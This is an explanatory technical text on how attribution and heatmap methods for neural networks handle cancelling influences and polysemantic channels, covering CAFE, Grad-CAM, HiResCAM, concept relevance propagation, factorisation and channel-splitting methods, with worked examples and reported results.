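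Dejl and colleagues found a similar case in a network trained to predict deaths among intensive-care patients. One of its hidden units responds to low blood oxygen and raises the predicted risk, but old age and a planned admission can cancel that response. For one such patient, most gradient-based methods gave blood oxygen a score of zero. CAFE with c = 1 gave it a positive score of 0.42. It gave the patient's age a positive score of 0.54 and a negative score of 0.27, because age raised the predicted risk through another unit and suppressed the one that responds to low oxygen.

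For fully connected ReLU networks and a reference of zero, Dejl and colleagues prove that CAFE with c = 1 neither hides nor underreports a minimal conflict at any single unit. A conflict is minimal if no smaller sets would already conflict. The guarantee does not extend to the whole network. In their example, ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)), the output is 0 for every x, but at x = 1 CAFE gives x a score of 1 and the bias a score of −1 because it treats the cancelled influence in the first unit as if it could reach the output.

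### How well CAFE performs

To test whether the scores reflect known conflicts, Dejl and colleagues generated data in which every continuous input has a binary switch. The correct output is a weighted sum of the continuous inputs, leaving out those whose switch is on. They trained small networks on this task and also built networks by hand that solve it exactly. The expected score of a cancelled input was its full effect, and the expected score of its switch was the same amount with the opposite sign. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the scores for ReLU networks:

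| Method | Trained, 2 continuous inputs | Trained, 5 continuous inputs | Hand-built, 2 continuous inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3.27 | 2.13 | 3.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.18 | 2.06 | 3.31 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 1.59 | 1.12 | 1.59 |
| CAFE, c = 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.13 | 1.66 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The comparison favours CAFE with c = 1, because the expected score is exactly what this version is designed to compute. A cancelled input has a Shapley value of half its full effect, because it counts only in the orders where it is added before its switch. The Shapley error is therefore about half the gradient error, and it isn't due to a mistake in the Shapley calculation. The large errors of the gradient-based methods are more informative, because those methods gave the cancelled inputs little or no credit.

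Dejl and colleagues ran a more neutral test on real data. They perturbed the inputs and measured infidelity, the error in predicting the new output from the attribution scores. On a credit dataset with large perturbations, infidelity for a fully connected network was 38.45 with gradient times input, 36.30 with Integrated Gradients, 31.80 with sampled Shapley values and 30.23 with CAFE at c = 0.5. On a dataset of adult incomes, the difference between gradient times input and CAFE was negligible (51.85 and 51.84). Across seven datasets, CAFE with c = 0.5 matched or beat every comparably fast method on fully connected networks, and it beat them on five of the seven on transformers. Shapley sampling was better on some datasets but took more than ten times as long on average.

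On real data, c = 0.5 usually did better than c = 1, so giving full weight to cancelled influence does not necessarily make an explanation more accurate. The experiments also leave out RevealCancel, the existing method closest to CAFE, because its only implementation did not work with the researchers' software. Only the proof and the worked examples therefore support preferring CAFE to RevealCancel.

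### How common conflicts are

Dejl and colleagues report that 49% of the units in their fully connected networks take part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. The share ranged from 31% to 80% across those networks and averaged 30% in the transformers. All of these networks process tabular data, such as credit records, and none is convolutional.

The 49% figure is also a proxy for conflict, since it is the average share of units that are inactive although their inputs are not all zero. Such a unit has no conflict if all its inputs push it down, but this is unlikely when it has many inputs. If 20 contributions were independently and equally likely to be positive or negative, all 20 would be negative about once in a million cases. By the same reasoning, though, almost every unit in a wide layer is pushed in both directions, whether it is active or not. The 49% therefore mostly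 measures how often units are off, and it doesn't indicate how large the cancelled influences are.

For convolutional layers, the nearest evidence concerns inhibition, meaning that the presence of some pattern lowers a channel's activation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, took the 100 ImageNet images that activate each channel most and pasted a small patch into a corner. The patch was either random or one of those that activate the channel least. They measured the average activation before the ReLU, where suppression can show up as a negative value:

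| Layer | Original images | With a random patch | With a least-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, final layer | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50, first block | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, second block | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-50, third block | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50, final block | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The least-activating patches lowered activation significantly more than random ones in all 512 final-layer channels of VGG-19 and in 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50. The test's design partly explains this consistency, because the experimenters chose the patches to which each channel responds least. The averages also combine all positions in a feature map, so a patch can lower the average by producing negative values in its own corner without cancelling anything where the object is. These figures therefore show that inhibition is widespread, but not how many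 conflicts there are.

Hesse and colleagues also tested the effect on ResNet-50's predictions. For each correctly classified image, they found the most important channel in the penultimate layer and pasted in eight patches that suppress it. This changed the prediction for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of this effect could come from new evidence for other classes, since a patch showing a different animal also activates that animal's detectors. When the researchers prevented every activation from rising above its original value, the suppressing patches changed 8.2% of predictions and the random patches changed 3.5%. Suppression alone therefore changed some predictions, but far fewer than the first result suggests.

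*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) comes closer to measuring conflict. It measures how each channel of ResNet-50, at each position, affects the network's output, then sums the positive and negative contributions separately across positions. In early layers, the sizes of the two sums rose and fell together within each channel, but less so in deeper layers. So a single early channel can raise the output at some positions and lower it at others, and a score summed over its whole feature map could be near zero even if both effects are large.

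Neither study measures how often or how strongly different channels cancel each other out at a later unit. Dejl and colleagues' image experiments compare conflict under different conditions and show example heatmaps, but do not report how common it is.

### Inhibition as ordinary computation

One could object that cancellation is part of how a network computes and needs no special treatment. A detector becomes selective by responding to one pattern and not responding when a competing pattern appears. Hesse and colleagues built a two-layer CNN that works this way, modelled on motion-sensitive cells in the fruit fly. Two channels detect movement to the right and movement to the left, and an output unit reads them with weights of 1 and −1. Because these weights are opposed, the unit responds to rightward movement but not to movement in both directions at once, which could be an approaching predator.

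Trained classifiers appear to use inhibition in a similar way. In ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues found a channel that responds to features of Border collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Such a channel helps distinguish similar classes. However, they picked the example patches by hand, and the full set for some channels included unrelated patterns.

Some inhibition has no obvious purpose. Hesse and colleagues also trained a small CNN to detect whether an image contains a green pixel. The output for "green" learned a negative weight on a channel that responds to red and blue pixels, although these pixels carried no information about whether the image contained a green one.

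An explanation should include conflicts, even though the objection is right that they are not defects. An output of 0 can mean that nothing relevant was present, or that a strong signal was present and something suppressed it. Only in the second case will removing part of the image activate the unit. Per-filter explanations usually don't distinguish the two cases. For the motion detector, Integrated Gradients and the most activating patches both showed only rightward movement. The label "rightward movement" is correct but incomplete, and someone relying on it would wrongly expect the detector to respond to movement in both directions at once.

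Hesse and colleagues changed standard methods in two ways to find the inputs that lower an output. They looked for the patches that activate a unit least, measured before the ReLU, and they calculated the attribution for one class on images of another. On an image with movement in both directions, the leftward movement then had a negative score.

An explanation that leaves out inhibition can make a remedy look more effective than it is. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, Hesse and colleagues added a coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. A common remedy penalises the network for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. The network could still use the patch as evidence against malignancy, which an explanation covering only support for the "benign" output would miss. A network trained with this remedy correctly classified only 17% of malignant test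 images with patches added. Penalising both kinds of evidence raised this to 43%.

Almost every unit in a wide layer receives both positive and negative influences, so reporting every conflict would be impractical. A conflict is worth reporting when it is large compared with the unit's usual output, because removing one side would then change that output substantially.

### When channels support different classes

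One filter can support "car" and another "dog" without conflicting, because the two channels may affect different outputs. Suppose a wheel channel and a fur channel each output 2. If the "car" score depends only on the wheel channel and the "dog" score only on the fur channel, both with weight 1, removing the fur channel leaves the "car" score at 2.

Whether two channels conflict can depend on whether the output is a score or a probability. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If car and dog are the only classes, the probability of "car" is 50% with both the wheel and fur channels present and 88% without the fur channel. The fur channel counteracts the wheel channel by raising the "dog" score, although it has no effect on the "car" score. Dejl and colleagues leave out the softmax when they explain classifiers, which avoids counting this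 competition between classes as a conflict.

A fur channel with a weight of −½ on "car" would lower that score from 2 to 1, so the two channels would conflict by the definition. But the network would only be combining evidence for and against a car. The conflict doesn't hide either channel's contribution, because the final score is a weighted sum and gradient times activation gives the correct values, 2 and −1.

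In their main image experiment, Dejl and colleagues trained four small CNNs on pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other, which both predicted the label. At test time they replaced the lower digit with either a random digit, which could point to a different label, or a picture of clothing. Both changes reduced the networks' highest class score by a similar amount, but the random digit tended to raise CAFE's conflict score more. That score is the smaller of the total positive and total negative influence, so it rises when there is strong evidence both for and against an output. Here it helped distinguish contradictory evidence from missing evidence, and a high value did not mean that any filter was faulty.

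## Heatmaps that combine all filters of a layer

The most familiar layer-wide explanation of a CNN is a heatmap laid over the input image. It adds up the feature maps of all the channels in a layer, so evidence for and against a class can cancel at a position before the reader sees either.

### How Grad-CAM builds the map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed what became the standard method. It starts with the score y of one class, before the softmax, and the feature maps A of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. For each channel k, it computes the gradient of y at every position of the feature map and averages it over the Z positions:

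α(k) = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂A(k, i, j)

Each channel now has a single weight. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps over all channels, with negative values set to zero:

heatmap(i, j) = ReLU( Σ α(k) · A(k, i, j) )

The heatmap is coarse, with 14 by 14 positions for the classifier VGG-16, so the software enlarges it to the size of the image and usually rescales its values from 0 to 1. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they want to show only what raises the score. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object.

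In many classifiers, including ResNets and DenseNets, the last convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average. One linear layer then computes the class score. If w(k) is the weight of channel k for the class, the order of the two sums can be swapped:

y = Σₖ w(k) · (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ A(k, i, j) + bias = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ w(k) · A(k, i, j) ] + bias

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) emphasises that the expression in square brackets is a class score for one position. The gradient is w(k)/Z at every position, so averaging it loses nothing. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM therefore gives the exact contribution of each position. An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), plots the bracketed expression directly. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared the two on a DenseNet-121 and found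 that, after rescaling, they differed by at most 0.000015, against a peak value of 31.25. Such a map only spreads the class score over the positions, so it isn't an independent check on the decision.

A "position" here is a cell of the feature map, which depends on a large window of the image. *Inferring the Class Conditional Response Map for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021) argues that a strong pattern elsewhere in that window can suppress the cell through negative weights in earlier layers. The cell is then inactive in the last layer, and the heatmap can't show why.

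### Cancellation between channels

Even an exact heatmap can mislead. For example, suppose a layer has three channels, P, Q and R, and only two positions, left and right. The network adds up the values in each channel's feature map (sum pooling) and multiplies each total by that channel's class weight.

| Channel | Feature map | Class weight | Contribution by position | Class score if ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
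| P | (4, 0) | 1 | (4, 0) | −3 |
| Q | (4, 0) | −1 | (−4, 0) | 5 |
| R | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |

The class score is 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 and the heatmap is (0, 1). The left position looks unused, although P and Q both respond strongly there and removing Q raises the score from 1 to 5.

The map correctly shows the net contribution. Covering the left side of the image so that P and Q both fall to 0 leaves the score at 1, as the map suggests. But the map is misleading as a picture of which parts of the image the network used. Removing only the pattern Q detects would raise the score to 5, and the heatmap gives no indication of this.

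The cancellation matters when P and Q respond identically to this image but differently to others. If they were exact duplicates, their weights would sum to 0 and the map would hide nothing that the network uses. The ReLU also hides the difference between zero and negative contributions. If Q's map were (6, 0), the left position would contribute −2 and the class score would be −1, but the displayed heatmap would still be (0, 1).

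In trained networks, channels with positive and negative weights often respond in the same places. Yasuki and Taki (2024), in *CAM Back Again*, made one heatmap from the positively weighted channels and another from the negatively weighted ones. They then drew a box around the highlighted region and measured how often it matched the labelled object. The table gives the percentage of matches:

| Network | ImageNet, positive weights | ImageNet, negative weights | Bird photographs, positive weights | Bird photographs, negative weights |
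|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 61.0 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| SLaK | 55.5 | 54.5 | 66.6 | 65.7 |
| RepLKNet | 60.1 | 7.4 | 79.0 | 30.9 |

In ConvNeXt and SLaK, channels with negative weights for a class locate the object as well as channels with positive weights do. In RepLKNet, the negatively weighted channels are largely inactive, so this overlap is not inevitable. Yasuki and Taki also describe a known effect of such overlap, in which the combined map shrinks to a bird's head because negatively weighted channels respond to its body. Their figures don't measure how much of the map cancels, because a bounding box records only where the map is strong. ConvNeXt's final feature maps can also contain negative values, and a negative weight on a negative value raises the class score.

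Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, looked for cancellation in reconstructed images. Shu projected each channel in ConvNeXt's last layer back to the pixels, multiplied each projection by its class weight, and added up the results. The bird received 42.5% of the squared intensity with either the positively or the negatively weighted channels alone, and 72.2% with all channels together. The foreground covers roughly 40% to 55% of the images, so each group's intensity was spread about evenly over the scene and was concentrated on the bird only when the groups were added together.

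This is suggestive, but the sum does not break down the class score. Shu's method normalises the projections without weighting them by channel activity, so a nearly silent channel can count as much as a strong one. The projections were also almost as diffuse before Shu trained the correction steps that sharpen them, so some of the spread comes from the method. In a vision transformer, a network without the usual convolutional layers, the full sum was no more focused than its two parts.

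### When the probabilities stay the same but the map changes

Whether P and Q cancel also depends on a choice that doesn't affect the network's predictions. Adding the same amount to all class scores leaves the softmax output unchanged. Oh and Noh (2025) point out in *Beyond Softmax* that adding a constant δ to one channel's weight for every class therefore changes no probability, but it changes the heatmap by δ times that channel's feature map.

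In the example, adding 1 to Q's weight for every class raises all the class scores by 4, so the network's predicted probabilities stay the same. But Q's weight for the explained class is now 0, and the heatmap becomes (4, 1). The left position has gone from irrelevant to dominant.

Training narrows the choice, because under gradient descent the classification loss never changes a channel's average weight across classes, and weight decay shrinks that average towards zero. The heatmap of a trained network therefore follows a convention that the predictions don't require. Explaining the difference between two class scores avoids the problem, because δ cancels out, but the reader must then choose a second class to compare against, and the map changes with that choice.

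Oh and Noh instead train a second output branch that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, and draw the heatmap from only the branch's positive weights. For CAM on a ResNet-50 that classifies birds, this reduced the average drop from 44.2% to 13.9%. The average drop is the fall in the class score when only the highlighted parts of the image remain visible. A map that highlights more of the image tends to do better on this test, whether or not it is more accurate. Accuracy in locating objects in ImageNet rose from 47.7% to 49.4% with CAM but fell from 41.1% to 40.3% with Grad-CAM.

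The new map also explains the new branch, while the original branch still makes the prediction. With the weights in the table, discarding the negative ones would give (4, 1), which shows that the left position matters but hides the evidence against the class.

### The error from averaging gradients

Grad-CAM can also go wrong with a single channel, where no channels can cancel each other. Suppose the channel's feature map is (1, 3), and the next layer has a separate weight for each position, 5 on the left and −1 on the right. The true contributions are 5 and −3, and the score is 2. Grad-CAM averages the two weights to 2 and produces the map (2, 6), which is brightest on the right, where the true contribution lowers the score.

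Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed to leave out the averaging:

HiResCAM(i, j) = Σ ∂y/∂A(k, i, j) · A(k, i, j)

The sum runs over the channels. In the example, HiResCAM gives (5, −3). Draelos and Carin prove that if a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the map's values add up to the class score minus its bias. They do not prove this for earlier layers or for networks with several fully connected layers. With global average pooling, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM are identical up to scale, so HiResCAM also gives (0, 1) for channels P, Q and R. HiResCAM corrects the averaging error but does not prevent cancellation between channels.

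Draelos and Carin compared the methods on a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, with the pooling removed, trained on photographs of 20 kinds of object. The distance between Grad-CAM's map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and network. HiResCAM's distance was always 0 because the true contributions are defined as what it computes, so only Grad-CAM's distances are informative.

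Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of heatmaps and favoured Grad-CAM's, the less accurate ones. For most classes, they judged Grad-CAM's maps to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the objects slightly better, with an average IoU of 31.8% on the ResNet, against 29.1% for the more accurate maps. Draelos and Carin argue that overlap does not test an explanation, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks.

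Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a test that doesn't depend on where the object is. They trained a version of VGG-16 with some weights fixed at zero, so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The model's top five guesses still included the correct class 87.0% of the time. They then gave the model images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part.

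Grad-CAM highlighted the invisible animal to some extent. The invisible part accounted for 22.7% of the map's length as a vector in one set of images and 21.6% in another. A completely uniform map would have scored 49% on this measure, so the error was moderate. Ablation-CAM, which sets each channel's weight by ablating that channel, did little better at 21.0% and 20.8%, because it also applies a single weight to each feature map.

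HiResCAM scored 0, but it also left 61% of the image blank. Much of that area did influence the output, because cells higher up in the feature map have windows that reach down into it. A blank area in a HiResCAM map therefore means that the cells there contribute nothing, but the pixels there may still matter.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of methods between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. It arranges the gradients in a table with one row per position and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces every column with its average, and HiResCAM keeps the whole table. SVD-Fusion CAM uses singular value decomposition to keep only the few spatial patterns that account for most of the table. On real images, the strongest pattern accounted for 30% to 35% of the squared gradient, and the first five together accounted for 63% to 69%.

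Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared three methods, all of which add up the channels. They divided the share of the heatmap that falls on the target by the target's share of the image, so a uniform map scores 1. On brain scans with tumours, Grad-CAM scored 1.65, HiResCAM 2.02 and the intermediate method 2.19. On everyday photographs, the scores were 1.53, 1.63 and 1.72. They proved that HiResCAM's map follows small changes in the class score most closely, but the intermediate method, which discards much of the gradient, was better at finding the target. Finding the target and describing the network's computation therefore seem to be different goals.

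### One map for each channel

The simplest way to expose cancellation is to draw two heatmaps, one for positive contributions and one for negative ones. For P, Q and R these are (4, 1) and (4, 0), which makes the conflict on the left obvious. This adds only one picture, but it doesn't show which channels are responsible. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* separates the two signs when it maps selected channels, but displays only the positive part.

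Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced, draws a separate map for each channel. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, whose basic rule for a unit j and its input i is

R(i ← j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what input i contributes to the sum zⱼ, and Rⱼ is the share of the score that unit j has received. CRP does the same but, at the chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel except the selected one to zero, so any relevance that reaches the pixels has passed through that channel. In the example, P, Q and R receive relevances of 4, −4 and 1, which add up to the class score.

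An ordinary relevance map for a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, highlighted mainly the head. The channel maps separated a red spot and a black eye on the head from dots on the body and stripes on the wings, and the dots were the most relevant feature. Channel maps can also show that channels with similar activations have opposite effects on a class.

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether the extra detail helps people. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it, and asked participants to judge from an explanation whether the border had affected the prediction. Guessing would give 50% in both columns:

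| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants did best with CRP but gave it the lowest rating for clarity. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident and the least accurate. The CRP explanations also included example images for each channel, which the others lacked, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from separating the channels. Participants also knew in advance which flaw to look for.

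The main drawback for the reader is the number of maps. A layer with 512 channels produces 512 maps for every image and class, so someone must choose which to show. Achtibat and colleagues rank channels from highest to lowest relevance, which puts the strongest evidence against a class last. A reader who saw only the top two maps in the example would see P and R and miss Q. Ranking channels by the magnitude of their relevance would avoid this.

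Like layer-wise relevance propagation, CRP can still miss a hidden conflict. If P and Q first fed a unit that computes ReLU(P − Q), both maps would be blank. CRP also treats each channel as a single concept, as does *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, which applies CRP to DNA sequences. If a channel responds to several unrelated things, its map will show where the channel was active but not which of those things activated it.

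### Grouping channels by factorisation

Matrix factorisation reduces the number of maps by grouping channels that are active together. *CRAFT* (2022) puts a layer's activations in a table A, with one row per image crop and one column per channel, and looks for two smaller tables whose product approximates it:

A ≈ U · Wᵀ, with no negative entries in U or W

Each column of W is a concept, a fixed mixture of channels, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. The crops come from images of one class, such as parachutes in an example from *Sparks of Explainability* (2025). For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and finds the non-negative amounts u that bring u · Wᵀ closest to the image's activations. Because no values are negative, concepts can only add to one another, which makes the mixtures easier to interpret.

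The reader now has perhaps ten concepts to examine instead of hundreds of channels. But the analyst has to choose the number of concepts, and a different choice can divide the channels differently. The method also requires non-negative activations, which a ReLU produces but some newer networks don't.

Grouping by activation can also put opposing channels into the same concept. In the example, the left position has activations (4, 4, 0) and the right position has (0, 0, 1). Two concepts reproduce these activations exactly. The first combines P and Q equally and has an amount of 4 on the left, and the second consists of R and has an amount of 1 on the right. The first concept shows that something is strongly present on the left, which the heatmap did not show. However, its effect on the class score is 4 − 4 = 0, so it looks irrelevant because the opposing effects of P and Q cancel within it.

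This can happen even when the approximation is close. Suppose on another image P and Q output 5 and 4 on the left, so together they raise the score by 1. The best fit uses 4.5 for both and reproduces 98.8% of the squared activation at that position, but the concept contributes 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 to the score, so the whole effect lies in the 1.2% that the factorisation leaves out. Before calling a concept unimportant, an analyst should therefore check the signs of the class weights within it and measure how much the score changes when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

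## Filters that respond to unrelated things

A heatmap for one channel is easy to read only if the channel responds to one thing. Some channels are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of channel 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate the channel contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it isn't detecting a subtle property that cats and cars share.

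A polysemantic channel responds to several features. This is the reverse of redundancy, where several channels respond to the same feature. The same layer can contain both.

### Polysemantic channels and superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity in a channel, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. Under this hypothesis, the layer represents more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own combination of channels, and these combinations overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) presents small models in which superposition fully explains the polysemanticity.

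Four channels are enough to show how it works. Suppose six features each activate a different pair of channels:

| Feature | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Boat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A later unit can detect cats by computing ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄). Its output is 2 for a cat and 0 for each of the other five features. Five similar units can detect the rest. A cat and a car together produce (2, 1, 1, 0), and the six units still produce the correct outputs. But a cat and a boat together produce (1, 1, 1, 1), and all six units output 0. The layer can therefore store six features in four channels only if certain pairs rarely occur together. *Zoom In* makes the same point about cars and dogs. This problem is smaller in wide layers, because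 the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of channels.

Every channel in this layer responds to three features, and every feature appears in two channels. The table has rank 4, so no channel is redundant by the rank test. Channels 1 and 2 look like duplicates if you test them only on pictures of cats, where their outputs are always the same, but merging them would make cars indistinguishable from dogs, and clocks from trees.

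Olah and colleagues found a similar arrangement in InceptionV1. One channel of the layer mixed4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this car feature over several channels that mainly detect dogs, and has no pure car detector. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs, the mixture can't be due to a failure to tell them apart.

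Superposition is one of several possible causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists three others. A layer may have fewer features than channels but represent them in directions that don't line up with single channels. It may represent features non-linearly. Or it may memorise its inputs in a code that has no meaningful features. The post doesn't demonstrate these cases in a real trained model, and its author thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of observed polysemanticity.

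The first alternative is easy to illustrate. A network can compute the product of two inputs from the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

and for this it needs channels that respond to x + y and x − y. An experimenter who varies x and y separately will find that a single channel responds to both, although there are only two features and no shortage of channels. Filter D in the four-filter layer is like this. It outputs 4 on the patches (4, 0) and (0, 4), so it could pass for a mixture of "bright on the left" and "bright on the right", but "total brightness" describes it in one phrase. Whether two things count as unrelated therefore depends partly on the concepts that the observer has available.

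The remedy depends on why a filter responds to unrelated things. If a layer has no more features than channels and represents them in perpendicular directions, rotating the axes can give each feature its own axis. In superposition, the layer represents more features than it has channels, so no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

### How mixed channels mislead

Of the ways to explain a single filter, a label is the most likely to miss one of the unrelated features. Network Dissection keeps only the highest-scoring concept for each filter, so it may label a filter that responds to cats and cars as a "cat" detector. Looking at the images that activate the filter most strongly helps only if both features activate it about equally. If cats raise its activation to 10 and cars only to 6, the top nine images will probably all show cats. An image optimised to activate the filter may show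 one of the features or a blend of them.

Ablation scores have a different problem, which is that they measure a channel's real effect on the outputs but don't describe what the channel detects. Setting channel 1 to zero on a picture of a cat leaves (0, 1, 0, 0). The cat unit's output falls from 2 to 1, and the outputs of the dog and tree units rise from 0 to 1, even though channel 1 responds to neither dogs nor trees.

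The weights between layers also become harder to interpret. *Zoom In* points out that if two channels have five meanings each, one connection between them stands for 25 possible relations between features.

Explanations that don't label what a channel detects are safer. If a channel contributes 3 to a class score on some image, that is true whatever the channel detects, and a layer-wide heatmap still adds up the contributions correctly. Calling that contribution "evidence from the cat detector" can be wrong, because the channel may have responded to something other than a cat.

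### Comparing what drives a filter for two classes

A channel that matters for two classes may detect something they share, such as the fur of two dog breeds, or it may detect two separate things. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) tells these cases apart by checking which channels in the previous layer activate the channel for each class. If the channel detects one thing, these earlier channels should be the same for both classes.

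The test for polysemantic channels was applied to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A channel counts as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the attribution to the class score in at least 75% of that class's training images. For a channel relevant to two classes, the test scores each earlier channel's contribution to it as activation times gradient, summed over positions. Averaging these scores over each class's training images gives one vector per class, with an entry for every earlier channel. The channel counts as polysemantic for that pair of classes if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is below 0.5.

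Channel 1660 is relevant to "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its two vectors have a similarity of 0.47, just below the threshold of 0.5. Hesse and colleagues chose this threshold by hand because almost all pairs of classes below it were far apart in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and so were unlikely to share visual concepts.

The next step splits the channel into three. Suppose the channel reads three earlier channels, for digits, edges and florets, with weights (2, 1, 2). The earlier channels output (2, 3, 0) for a clock and (0, 3, 2) for a cauliflower. Multiplying by the weights gives contributions of (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4), which have a cosine similarity of 0.36. The first new channel drops the floret connection, which mainly serves cauliflowers, and has weights (2, 1, 0). The second drops the digit connection, which mainly serves clocks, and has weights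 (0, 1, 2). Both include the edges, so subtracting a residual channel with weights (0, 1, 0) avoids counting them twice. For the clock, this gives 7 + 3 − 3 = 7, the original value.

The sum is exact for every input as long as no non-linear function is applied to the parts before they are added. For example, 5 and −2 sum to 3, but applying a ReLU to each part first would give 5.

For all the channels that failed the similarity test, Hesse and colleagues measured the activation of each part on validation images, as a percentage of the original channel's activation:

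| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

The separation is clear, and the residual is too small to need explaining. The values above 100% mean that the dropped connections had been lowering the activation, so inputs that help detect the second concept count slightly against the first. The rows should add up to 100% once the residual is subtracted, but they add up to 105% and 104%. A constant left out of the parts could account for the excess, though Hesse and colleagues don't discuss it.

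The top images for each of the two parts of channel 1660 came from only one of the classes. The optimised images were also cleaner, though some faint cauliflower texture remained in the clock channel.

This experiment doesn't measure how many channels are polysemantic. The layer has 2,048 channels, so an equal share of the attribution would be about 0.05%, and the test counts only channels with at least 3%, about sixty times that share. Superposition stores features by spreading them over many channels. If a feature were spread evenly over 50 channels, each would get 2%, and the test would miss it. The test also requires labeled classes, so it can't detect mixtures of things that ImageNet doesn't name.

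A low similarity also shows only that the channel can be reached by two routes, which may both carry the same concept. For example, the unit that computes |x₁ − x₂| by adding A and B receives contributions of (2, 0) on the patch (3, 1) and (0, 2) on (1, 3). The similarity of these contributions is 0, but the unit detects one thing, an edge of either polarity. *Zoom In* describes a more elaborate case in InceptionV1, where separate pathways detect dog heads facing left and right, and later channels combine the two. The test can also miss a channel that responds to both cars and dogs. If the earlier channels are themselves mixtures of the two, its input may come from the same channels each time, which gives a high similarity.

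### Splitting a channel without labels

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for class labels and the residual. It handles linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, where a unit's sum at one position is w · q + b, and q is the outputs of the earlier channels at that position.

The method first collects the positions in a large set of images where the unit is most active, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. For each position it computes a contribution vector by multiplying every weight by the corresponding input:

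c = (w₁q₁, w₂q₂, …, wₙqₙ)

It scales these vectors to length 1, so that only the pattern of contributions matters, not their strength. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then finds dense groups among them, leaving out ambiguous vectors and determining the number of groups from the data. Each group is represented by an average of its vectors, weighted towards those assigned to it with more confidence.

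Each group becomes a subunit, and the method divides the original weights among the subunits one input at a time. If an input's entry is clearly larger in some representatives than in the rest, the corresponding subunits share its weight equally. If no subunits stand out, all of them share it. For each unit, the method sets the margin for "clearly larger" between 0.05 and 1, choosing the value that best separates the subunits' responses. It divides the bias in a similar way.

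In the example with weights (2, 1, 2), the two representatives are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The digits go to the first subunit, the florets to the second, and each gets half of the edges. The following table compares this split with the one from Hesse and colleagues:

| Part | Weights | Output on the clock | Output on the cauliflower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original channel | (2, 1, 2) | 7 | 7 |
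| Hesse, first new channel | (2, 1, 0) | 7 | 3 |
| Hesse, second new channel | (0, 1, 2) | 3 | 7 |
| Hesse, residual (subtracted) | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
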